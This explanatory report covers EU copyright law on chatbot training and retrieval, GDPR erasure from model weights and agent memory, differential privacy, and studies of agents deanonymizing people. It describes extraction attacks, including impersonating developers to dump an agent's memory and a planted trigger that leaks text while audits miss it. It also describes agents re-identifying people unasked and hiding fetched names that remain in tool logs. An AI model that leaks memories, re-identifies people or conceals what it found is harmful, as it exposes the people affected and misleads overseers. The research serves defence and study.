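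The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, two about training and two about answers. In important cases, one of the Court's Advocates General, an independent adviser, proposes a solution before the judges deliberate. Maciej Szpunar delivered his proposal, the first from an Advocate General on generative AI, on November 3, 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). It does not bind the judges, though they usually follow their advisers. They have not yet given judgment, and Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google*, expects a ruling in the coming months.

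### Training and the trained model

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two training questions because they are hypothetical, and the answers would not affect the dispute in Budapest. Nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, the publishers' right would not apply, because it covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training.

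Szpunar still gives his views on training, but warns that some of them are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. People have long disagreed about whether training copies anything in the legal sense. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study that Google funded, argues that it does not, because training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the protected expression. Szpunar concludes that using works for training does involve reproducing them, but he also thinks that an exception in EU law generally permits those reproductions, so his conclusion does not count against Google.

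The exception covers text and data mining, and OpenAI also invoked it in Munich. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes the two limits that Szpunar attaches to it. First, a developer may not collect text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. Second, the owner of a work can refuse to allow mining, but for online content the refusal must be machine-readable.

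International copyright law adds a three-step test. An exception must apply to a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner. His application of this test is the most contestable part of his view on training, since AI companies already pay for some of the text they train on. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), he accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. But he expects individual licences to carry high transaction costs, and concludes that the test does not require a narrower reading of the exception.

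Szpunar examines the trained model separately from its training. The issue is whether weights that can output a text contain a copy of it, which the Munich court decided against OpenAI. The dolphin article can't help settle this because there is no evidence that Gemini was trained on it, let alone memorized it. If the judges follow the advice and refuse the training questions, the appeal court in Munich will get no binding answer from this case and will have to decide the issue itself or send its own question to Luxembourg.

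### From the fetched page to the answer

The two remaining questions are about RAG, and here the opinion could change what chatbot companies have to do. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* points out that an answer written from a fetched page may have no connection with the copies made for training. The blog also complains that the Advocate General used the words training, grounding (Google's name for RAG) and RAG interchangeably at the hearing. The written opinion distinguishes training from RAG. RAG, unlike training, counts as an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right applies to it.

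Copying can happen before the model writes anything, because the software has to download the page, hold it in memory and place its text in the context. EU law defines reproduction broadly enough to include these temporary copies. Szpunar finds that they are sometimes legally relevant and sometimes freely permitted, depending on the circumstances. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot that gets around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, can infringe the publisher's right of reproduction. Schrepel and Rijo both read unlawful access as sufficient by itself, which would mean that the chatbot can infringe even if its answer repeats only facts.

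If the chatbot reached the page lawfully, whether its answer infringes the publisher's right depends on the wording. That right protects an article's expression but not the news in it. An answer reproduces the article when it recognisably reuses so much of that expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. The publishers in New York mean almost the same thing when they call a summary substitutive.

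A chatbot may report that Kozsó has wanted for more than 20 years to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, because anyone may repeat a fact. But if its answer follows the article's order and repeats its turns of phrase and quotations, a reader has no reason left to visit the site. Changing some of the words does not by itself put the answer outside the law's reach, according to a view Rijo reports. Bonadio and Guadamuz would allow chatbots to do more. In their view, summaries that paraphrase content within "very short extracts" fall outside the right.

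If a chatbot gives one user an answer in which an article is recognisable, that answer is a reproduction. It does not by itself make the article available to the public, because people must be able to access the article from a place and at a time they choose. The Advocate General considers the right of making available infringed, as a rule, when the article's form of expression appears systematically in answers to questions about it. To prove that, a publisher would have to ask many questions and keep the answers, much as the New York publishers did with their 75 examples.

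Even when the user asked for the summary, the company behind the chatbot is responsible under either of two conditions given by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Either the use is inherent in its business model, or the company has failed to take suitable measures that counter such use credibly and effectively. The second condition gives companies a reason to build filters, though Cornelißen notes that the Advocate General's opinion does not specify which measures would be suitable. According to Schrepel, the Advocate General thinks Google seems to have suitable measures in place.

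Like Company's example probably fails these tests, because an answer about an imaginary pool is no substitute for reading the article. Advocate General Szpunar doubts that the answer infringes. It is also uncertain whether Gemini fetched the page. Szpunar presumes that it used Like Company's articles, but Command reportedly also invents details and attributes them to real publishers, even with RAG off. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) found that the Hungarian court appeared to misdescribe some of the technology. A log of the chatbot's page requests would show whether it fetched the article.

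### Who can afford to refuse

Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open on the web has implicitly agreed to their use by chatbots. Like Company replied that it had agreed only to appear in Google's search results. The Advocate General sides with the publisher because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may disappear from search results. A publisher that allows the bots under those conditions has not consented to anything they do beyond search.

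Google welcomed the part of the opinion about training. It added that Gemini "learns linguistic patterns to create original outputs rather than replicating content" and that publishers can opt out, as Kitson reports. The remark about patterns describes what happens in the weights, so it doesn't answer a complaint about articles that Gemini copies from a website into its context. The European Publishers Council, an industry group, wants a clear line between allowing a search engine to index an article and authorising an AI answer that replaces it. Its director, Angela Mills Wade, said publishers should not have to choose between appearing in search and protecting their rights.

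The Advocate General thinks publishers are in a strong position to bargain, because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, and publishers can block bots and sue over answers in which their articles are recognisable. Schrepel disagrees, because a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing most of its readers, while Google can take the same news from another publisher. He points out that the Advocate General's opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined this market since 2020. Schrepel is very likely right about small sites that depend on search traffic. A newspaper with paying subscribers and exclusive reporting has more to withhold, but anyone can use the facts in its exclusives as soon as it publishes them.

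The European Copyright Society, a group of academics whom no interested party funds, had already urged the Court to be cautious in May 2026. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) consider Like Company's complaint about the chatbot plausible, but they call the facts of the referral murky and its possible consequences far-reaching. A judgment on training that began with one garbled summary would bind courts across the EU in cases with much better evidence. The Court could avoid this by following the Advocate General's advice to leave the training questions aside, though his long discussion of them gives the judges plenty of material if they want to go further.

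### Ways to stop a fetch

A publisher or a chatbot company can stop an article from being fetched at several points between the question and the answer. Some of these measures also keep articles out of future training data, but none changes a model that has already been trained.

Crawler opt-outs, such as a ban in robots.txt, take the least effort and give the weakest protection. Cornelißen reports that the Advocate General accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out, as valid ways to refuse training. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also intend to honour a new common signal in robots.txt, but it covers only training, so a chatbot's answer can still include an article the site published that morning. A company can also ignore an opt-out, as the New York publishers say Cohere did.

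A paywall works whether or not a bot complies, because the publisher's server withholds the full text from anyone who has not logged in. If the Court follows the opinion, a company that gets around the paywall will also risk a lawsuit, whatever its chatbot then does with the text. But a paywall doesn't help sites like Like Company's, which need non-paying readers to sell advertising. It also can't stop a chatbot from getting the same facts from another outlet.

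A publisher that grants a licence allows the use in return for payment, and can set conditions on how much the chatbot quotes and whether it links to the article. A licence to fetch has an advantage for the publisher over a licence to train. When it runs out, the publisher can close its site to the bot, and the chatbot loses access to its new articles. A developer whose training licence runs out still has the trained weights. This somewhat supports the Advocate General's optimism about bargaining, at least for publishers whose reporting a chatbot can't easily replace.

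With a source blocklist, the chatbot company, or a business that builds on its model, lists sites that the search tool may not open. One entry blocks every article on a site, even when a user asks for that site by name, but it doesn't block copies of those articles on other sites. The company must also be willing to block articles it gains from fetching, so in practice a publisher may need a court order, or a credible threat of one, to get its site listed.

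Limits on quotation come last, after the fetch and before the user sees the answer. Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, capping the length of borrowed passages, and comparing the answer with the original. The comparison is easier here than for memorized text, because a filter against recalled lyrics needs a list of every protected song, while a system that has just fetched three articles only has to check the answer against those three. It can look for long runs of shared words and have the model rewrite them or replace them with a link. It will still miss an answer that paraphrases an article sentence by sentence. Such an answer may infringe under the Advocate General's test and would be hard for a program to distinguish from an honest summary.

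A RAG system searches for its sources each time a user asks a question. If a publisher deletes an article or a company blocks the publisher's site, the next search can't bring that page into the context unless the search service has kept a copy. Deleting the page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Only retraining or unlearning could remove what the weights hold, though for most news articles that may be little, if Command is typical. The company still has to train its model to report when a search finds nothing, or users who ask for the deleted article may get an invented one.

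## Deleting personal data from weights and from an agent's memory

People ask AI companies to delete information about themselves, which an agent can hold both in its model's weights and in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. In an invented example, a sports club's website once listed Mia Müller as treasurer, with her home address, and an AI company trained a model on the page. Years later, Müller books her holidays through the company's agent and mentions that she has coeliac disease. When she closes her account, she asks the company to delete everything it has about her. Her address may be in the model's weights, and her diagnosis is in the agent's memory.

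Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it doesn't apply to anonymous data. A note in Müller's account that she has coeliac disease is plainly personal data. But lawyers first have to settle whether the weights contain any personal data, because if they don't, there is nothing to erase.

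### Is Mia Müller in the model?

HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that language models store no personal data. Its example, which is also the source of the name Müller in this report, is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). The model processes the name as the tokens M, ia, Mü and ller. Its weights make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would form Mühe, the German word for effort. The authority considers this a pattern in the German language, not information about a woman.

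On this view, Müller can ask the company to correct or erase what its chatbot writes about her and what she typed into it, but these rights don't extend to the model itself. Another business could store the model on its own server without any duty under the GDPR, and could use it even if the developer had trained it unlawfully. The Danish authority took a similar position in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

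The argument about tokens is flawed because it would apply equally to an address book, whose individual letters also mean nothing by themselves. If the words "Treasurer: Mia Müller" make one street and house number nearly certain to follow, the model's weights hold information about her, not just about which syllables go together. In November 2025 the Munich regional court rejected a similar argument about song lyrics, though under copyright law.

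HmbBfDI's better argument is that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort. EU law counts only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, which excludes illegal means and those that take disproportionate time or money. Extraction takes expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to tell a remembered address from an invented one. One well-known extraction experiment cost only $200, but the authority replies that this covered 25 million queries, not the researchers' skill or the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text. It adds that deliberately defeating a model's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

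However, an attacker who wants to harass Müller doesn't need to prove where the address came from. They could check it just by ringing the doorbell.

### The European test

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued that December, the board gave no single answer for all models. It found that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, or weights, and that someone may later be able to extract it.

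Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain them by asking it questions, on purpose or by accident. The test must be met for every person in the training data, and it covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who get hold of the model without permission. A national authority can therefore demand more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

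The EDPB says the likelihood must be "insignificant" but gives no number. It expects the company to document its precautions and tests. If an authority can't confirm from these documents that the precautions worked, it may find the company in breach. Passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

Xiong and colleagues report that models seldom memorize text that is rare in the training data, so Müller's address is probably not extractable if it appeared on a single page. But the EDPB's test covers everyone in the data, and models memorize a lot about well-known people. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* notes that users can get statements about a person without naming that person, for instance by asking a chatbot who heads the Swiss data protection authority. Hardly any large language model is anonymous under a literal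 reading of the test.

VISCHER proposes a middle way, which treats the prompt as the means of identification and decides for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. The same weights might then hold personal data in a chatbot for looking people up but not in a tool for translating manuals. This would suit companies that build products on other companies' models, but it would help Müller less, because her rights would depend on which product she complained about.

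### What regulators have added since

On July 7, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which updates the EU's guidance on anonymous data. The public could comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Following a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the draft makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. A hospital may be able to identify the patients in a file while a research institute that receives the file can't. But if the holder is likely to pass the data on to someone who could identify the people in them, the data are personal for the holder too. A developer that publishes its model's weights would struggle to argue that nobody who downloads them could identify anyone.

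The EDPB's draft weakens both of Hamburg's arguments. The EDPB says information can relate to a person even if the connection only emerges after some processing, and it mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models. It also expects AI agents to reduce the effort of identifying people by making it cheaper and faster. Under the draft, a legal ban on an attack counts for little if there is evidence that people ignore it.

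One of the draft's examples does support Hamburg. An analyst tries to infer everyone's salary in a large organisation and gets one right, but can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't consider that person identified. By the same reasoning, an attacker who gets 100 different addresses for Müller from a model has learned little, even if one is correct. This protection is weak, though, because an agent with a search tool could check all 100 in minutes.

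These rules may change again. In summer 2026, EU institutions were negotiating reforms that could alter the definition of personal data, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026).

### What the company can do about the weights

A data protection authority can fine a developer that has trained a model unlawfully, or order it to erase some or all of the training data, or even the model. The order must be proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. An authority is therefore unlikely to order a company to destroy a large model over one treasurer's address.

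The company will more likely drop the club's page from the training data for its next model and try to keep the current one from giving the address. The EDPB mentions output filters for this, as well as unlearning, whose reliability is disputed. To block Müller's address with a filter, the company has to keep the address it was asked to delete, or at least a fingerprint of it. If the club's page is still online, an agent with a search tool can also fetch it.

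Deleting the address before training would avoid these problems. The EDPB suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object, and that they replace names and email addresses with invented ones. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommends that developers delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible and take measures against memorization. But Müller can't use the waiting period to object if she doesn't know that a company has copied the page, and under the same draft, developers don't always have to inform people individually.

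### Differential privacy

In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB imagines a company that produces a result from a dataset including John Smith's records, then produces it again without them. If both results reveal the same thing about Smith, the EDPB reasons, the information comes from data about people like him and not from his own. Likewise, a model would guess that Müller speaks German whether or not it had trained on the club's page. But if it can give her house number only after training on the page, it got the number from her data.

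Differential privacy turns this comparison into a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let S and S′ be any two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set O of possible trained models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ O]

One record can therefore make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, including the results of anything an attacker later does with the model. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5. A common, looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

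To achieve this, the developer limits how far any one record can shift the weights during training and adds random noise to the shifts. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The model is then less likely to learn Müller's address, but also less likely to learn useful rare facts, such as the symptoms of an uncommon disease. The developer has to apply this method during training, so it can't help with a deletion request for a model that already exists.

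The guarantee also covers only a single record, and one person can appear in many. If 30 pages mention Müller, the simple rule for all of them together gives a factor of e^(30ε). For ε = 1, that is about ten trillion, which guarantees nothing. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that this rule overstates how much a model can memorize from repeated copies of one text. But the protection still weakens as copies accumulate, and a developer can't easily find all the web pages about one person and treat them as a single record.

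### Memorized but not extractable, and the reverse

Companies and researchers often treat differential privacy as protection against both memorization and extraction. Che and colleagues calculated exactly how much it limits each.

They measure memorization by how much higher a model scores on a text when the text was in its training data than when another text took its place. The score runs from 0 to 1 and could be, for instance, the probability that the model gives to the correct words. Under ε-differential privacy, the average difference is at most

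tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.99 for ε = 5.

The limit on extraction depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the secret anyway. Call κ the attacker's best chance of guessing it without having Müller's record in the model's training data. Training on the record can raise that chance to no more than the smaller of

e^ε × κ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

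If ε is 5 and the secret is a random six-digit code, κ is one in a million and the attacker's chance stays below about one in 6,700. If the secret is Müller's house number and the attacker knows that she lives in one of 50 houses on a street, κ is 2% and the limit is 99%, which gives her almost no protection. The researchers prove that some training procedures reach the limit for values of κ arbitrarily close to any given value, so the formula isn't overcautious. At the same ε, differential privacy therefore protects passwords and account numbers much better than addresses, ages and diagnoses.

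Che and colleagues also show that a low memorization score does not rule out extraction. These scores are usually based on the probability a model gives each word of a text, given the words before it. A text can have an unremarkable score even though the model prints it in full when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. A high score doesn't guarantee extraction either, because the model can give so many decoys the same probability as the memorized text that an attacker can't tell which one is real.

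The researchers built a model with such a trigger at the scale of billions of weights. A single prompt recovered the planted text word for word, while commonly used audits detected nothing wrong. An honest developer is unlikely to build such a model by accident, because doing so requires control over the training run, and adding a few documents to someone else's training data isn't enough. But an authority checking whether a company has deleted something can't assume the company is honest. It should try to extract the text as well as compute scores, and even then it may miss something, since none of the audits the researchers tried caught every planted leak.

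### How an agent remembers a diagnosis

Nothing this complicated is necessary to find Müller's diagnosis, because the agent has written it down. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, describe the usual steps:

1. Writing. At the end of a conversation, the system saves what the user said. Müller's message was "I have coeliac disease, so I need a hotel with a gluten-free breakfast."
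2. Summarising. A language model condenses the conversation, perhaps to "Has coeliac disease, needs gluten-free food." Some systems skip this step.
3. Indexing. A smaller model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Retrieving. Months later, Müller asks for a restaurant in Rome. The system turns her question into an embedding q and compares it with the embedding n of every note, using the cosine of the angle between them, (q · n) / (|q| × |n|). It places the k most similar notes in the context.
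5. Answering. The model processes the notes together with the question and suggests a restaurant with gluten-free pasta.

This is retrieval-augmented generation from a private collection of notes, though to Müller it looks like recall because the agent seems to know about her illness without looking anything up. The company can therefore show Müller her notes and correct or delete any of them within seconds, which it can't do with anything in the weights. The legal dispute about weights doesn't arise either, because even HmbBfDI accepts that people have rights over personal data that an AI system gets from a database.

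### Useful memories and leaked secrets

An agent can use what it remembers about a user to help them, but it can also reveal those memories to someone else who questions it. Chen and colleagues measured both effects on 500 sets of past conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark for the long-term memory of chat assistants. Personalization recall is the share of questions about the user that the agent answers correctly. For the adversarial extraction rate, the researchers hid random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in the conversations and counted how many the agent repeated verbatim. They asked for a code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as developers who needed a dump of its memory. The codes were new, so no model could have learned them in training.

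They varied how much the system condensed the conversations and whether it retrieved one, three or six notes. Averaged over the number of notes, the results were:

| Model | What the memory stores | Personalization recall | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Full messages | 57% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Key facts | 52% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | One sentence per conversation | 50% | 27% |
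| GPT-4o-mini | Full messages | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Key facts | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | One sentence per conversation | 52% | 2% |

Both models are small and no longer new, but most of the effect comes from what the system stores, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern on a smaller sample. Storing key facts instead of full messages cut extraction by about 60% but also lowered recall by about five points.

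When the notes contained full messages, retrieving more of them helped both the user and the attacker. Going from one note to six raised Gemma's recall from 46% to 66% and its extraction rate from 47% to 90%. When the notes contained key facts, the number retrieved did not affect extraction on this benchmark, but on a second benchmark with longer histories, the extraction rate still rose from 20% to 34% as the system retrieved more notes.

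GPT-4o-mini never gave a code to the supposed developers. But in a comparison on 100 of the histories, it revealed 66% of the codes from full messages when asked directly. Its training taught it to refuse requests that look like attacks, but not polite questions.

The 60% reduction applies to random codes, not diagnoses. A model that lists the key facts about a traveller is likely to drop XQ7-VIOLET-3829 and keep coeliac disease. In the researchers' own figures, summarising barely changed the share of facts that Gemma's answers paraphrased, from 44% to 43%. Summarising is a good way to remove a password that Müller once typed by mistake, but it won't hide her illness from someone who borrows her laptop.

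### What survives deletion

Chen and colleagues then told the system to forget the codes and questioned the agent again, using only 50 histories. With key facts in memory, Gemma revealed 21% of the codes when the system deleted nothing, and still 21% when the system deleted the codes from the original messages but left the summaries alone. GPT-4o-mini revealed 22% after the same kind of deletion.

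Three other methods brought the rate to zero for both models: writing new summaries from the cleaned messages, removing the code from every copy, and replacing it everywhere with "REDACTED". All three work because they change the summaries, so the system has to record which summaries came from which messages.

A company could easily get this wrong without noticing. Suppose Müller keeps her account and asks the company only to forget her illness. The company deletes her message and confirms the deletion, and a search of the stored messages for "coeliac" finds nothing. But the agent keeps recommending gluten-free restaurants because the summary still exists.

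For a real diagnosis, the 21% is probably too low. The agent didn't reveal more codes mainly because the summaries had already dropped most of the others, and a summary would rarely drop an illness. The zeros are probably too low as well, because the test looked only for exact codes and a diagnosis can survive in other words. If the company deletes every note that contains "coeliac disease" but keeps one about a gluten-free bakery in Rome, the agent or anyone who questions it can still infer the diagnosis.

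Other copies may remain. When the system cleaned only the original messages, it kept their old embeddings. Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could recover information from embeddings or from caches, the temporary copies that software keeps for speed. The company's tool logs may also contain the diagnosis, and the company may have a duty to keep them.

Agent memory loses its main advantage over weights if the company trains a model on it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) shows that this is a practical concern. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. The commission told them this would violate the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about not training on especially sensitive data, such as health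 data, but talks on that continue.

Müller told the agent her diagnosis directly, so the promise about private messages may not cover it, though the rules on health data do. If the company trained a model on her notes before she asked it to delete them, it could erase every note and summary and still not know whether the diagnosis was in the weights.

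## Personal data gathered or leaked through tools

An agent can gather or leak personal data even if its model hasn't memorized any. Suppose the agent that books Mia Müller's holidays no longer has any information about her, and the company filters her address out of its next model. If the sports club's old page is still online, another agent can combine it with whatever else is on the web about her. An agent can also send data from a mailbox it is allowed to read to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

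### A cat's name in a page's code

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that privacy involves much more than memorization. They give the example of a request to ChatGPT's deep research, an agent that searches the web at length before it answers. The agent found the name of someone's cat in an HTML comment, a note in a web page's code that browsers don't display but anyone can read by opening the code. Some websites ask for a pet's name before they reset a password, so the name could help a thief take over an account.

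Besides the cat's name, a thief needs to know whose cat it is, which email address the owner uses and where the owner has accounts. Each of those facts may also be on a public page. Companies that compile such facts have long defended themselves by saying that they use only public information. The software company Lotus said this when it planned Marketplace Households, a database of American consumers that drew 30,000 letters of protest.

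In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) answers this defence with the example of a man whom four people notice on the same day. One sees him in chinos and a blue polo shirt. Another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of them has learned anything he would mind a passer-by knowing, but someone with all four observations could start a file on him. Before computers, compiling such a file took so much work that people could safely assume nobody would do it.

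Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (*Privacy in Context*, 2007) judges a flow of personal information by the norms of the setting it comes from. These norms cover the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent. Müller's club published her address so that members could reach their treasurer. If an agent combines the address with a friend's post about her fortnight in Rome and gives both to a burglar, the recipient and the condition have changed, even though nobody has revealed a secret.

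One objection is that the theory judges new practices by old norms and so resists any change. Nissenbaum partly accepts this and treats a broken norm as a warning, not as proof of wrongdoing. A journalist who combines public records to show that a treasurer stole from a club takes information out of its original setting, yet most people would approve. The theory therefore can't give an agent a simple rule, but it does show why "it was public anyway" is a weak defence. Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, adds that "public" has no set definition in law or policy, although people often use the word to justify surveillance.

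### Five incident types and 1,322 papers

Mireshghallah and Li divide privacy incidents involving language models into five types. To see which types researchers study, Mireshghallah and Li collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, drawn from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer security. GPT-4.1 selected and sorted the papers, and its sorting was 96% accurate on a sample of 50.

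| Incident type | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model outputs personal data from its training text | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | A company exposes its users' conversations or hands them over | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An agent passes on private data from its context | 2.0% |
| Indirect attribute inference | A model works out a trait, such as where someone lives, from ordinary text or a photo | 5.8% |
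| Direct attribute aggregation | An agent collects facts about a person from public pages | 0.2% |

Training data leakage and direct chat leakage account for 92% of the papers, and the other three types account for 8%. The cat example falls under direct attribute aggregation, which was the subject of about three papers in ten years. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that researchers have focused on the wrong problems.

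The survey shows that researchers have neglected this area, but a count of papers doesn't measure harm. The survey starts in 2016, years before agents that search the web were on sale, so older papers could hardly have studied them. Its categories are also broad. For example, training data leakage includes work on stealing models, and direct chat leakage includes methods for training a model without collecting everyone's data on one server. Mireshghallah and Li partly attribute the imbalance to the large research communities that have grown up around such methods.

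The largest incidents in the survey are also direct chat leaks, not the neglected types. They include a breach that exposed more than 34 million messages and a sharing button that made over 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok searchable. For aggregation, the survey offers mostly anecdotes. Its criticism is stronger within direct chat leakage, since better encryption would not have stopped users from pressing a misleading button. Showing that the neglected types do more harm would require counting victims and losses for each type, which the survey does not attempt. Researchers have, however, begun to measure what agents can do.

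### Putting names to anonymous accounts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the right answers. They had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of its guesses were right. It mostly gave no name for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. To prevent misuse, the researchers did not publish the agent or its exact instructions.

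People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The agent identified 25% of one smaller group of Reddit users and 52% of another. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published without names, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

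A real attacker also faces many accounts that can't be matched to anyone. The researchers studied this problem by splitting Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and having models match the parts among 10,000 candidates. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match, t the share of those that the system matches correctly, and w the share it matches to the wrong person. Let f be the share of accounts without a match for which it makes a guess anyway. The share of guesses that are right is then

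πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

When t = 50%, w = 5% and f = 5%, and every account has a match, 91% of the guesses are right. If only one account in 100 has a match, 9% are right, because false guesses about the other 99 far outnumber the correct ones.

An attacker can compensate by keeping only the most certain guesses. Lermen and colleagues report that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could get 90% of its guesses right and still find about 9% of the people who could be found. The evidence for that figure is weak, because the system would have to make a false guess on only about one in a million accounts without a match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no false guesses on those, the true rate could still be one in 2,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its guesses would be right. The Hacker News result is better evidence, but it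 covers people who have left plenty of clues.

Identifying the person behind an account attaches their name to everything the account has written. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 40 search histories from a notorious release of AOL users' queries and confirmed that it had identified ten people. Searches about an illness, a debt or a family crisis were then linked to a named person.

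### What the weights contribute

An agent that names an anonymous person may have found the name on the web or recalled it from training. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) separated the two. The researchers started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about themselves. A model used each person's details to write an invented interview about using AI at work, and the researchers removed the names. They then asked 15 setups, each a model with particular settings, to name the interviewees, and blocked search results from the forum where the introductions were posted.

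The five best setups named 47–48% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Without the search tool, those two models and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, also open-weight, still named 15–28%.

In about 22% of all interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any page had shown it, using search to check a guess from its weights. In another 19%, it did so only after a fetched page had shown the name. When the researchers repeated these interviews without search, the model still got 81% of the first group right but only 25% of the second. Deleting a web page would therefore protect some people but do little for others whom the model can already identify from its weights.

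This partly counts against the position paper, which holds that word-for-word memorization is overrated as a threat to privacy. Kimi K3 didn't need to recite any text to identify these people, but it needed facts about them in its weights. That is also memorization, and a test that looks only for copied passages would miss it.

The study's percentages don't apply to the general population, since everyone in it had put themselves forward in public. The agents' confidence ratings are more worrying. When the six strongest setups rated a name highly likely, they were right 89–97% of the time, so an attacker could ignore the doubtful names and rely on the rest. The errors also do harm, because when the right name was in the search results but the agent chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases.

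### Why refusing to name people isn't enough

Models can be trained or instructed not to identify people, but Ko and colleagues found that this control can't depend on spotting a suspicious request. They gave agents pairs of invented records, one anonymous and one with names, that shared a few clues. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the task was ordinary analysis and nobody had asked who the person was. With a privacy instruction, agents identified people less often but also did worse at the analysis.

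Wen and Li tested such an instruction on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 setups had solved. The average share of people named fell from 75% to 22%. But agents that withheld the name had already fetched it in 37% of cases, and still described the person in detail in 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a name, yet it had fetched the right one in 62% of the interviews. An output filter would have found no name in those answers, but anyone with access to the tool log could have read it.

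Changing the text before publication protects it even from people who ignore such instructions. Masking the remaining names of places and organisations lowered the average only to 62%, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without names. Replacing such details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but a researcher can't use an interview with false facts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a more careful rewriting method that keeps 72–76% of a text's usefulness. None of these methods can help with posts already published under a pseudonym.

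The companies that run models could also check their customers' requests for attempts to identify people. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### Labels on a user's private data

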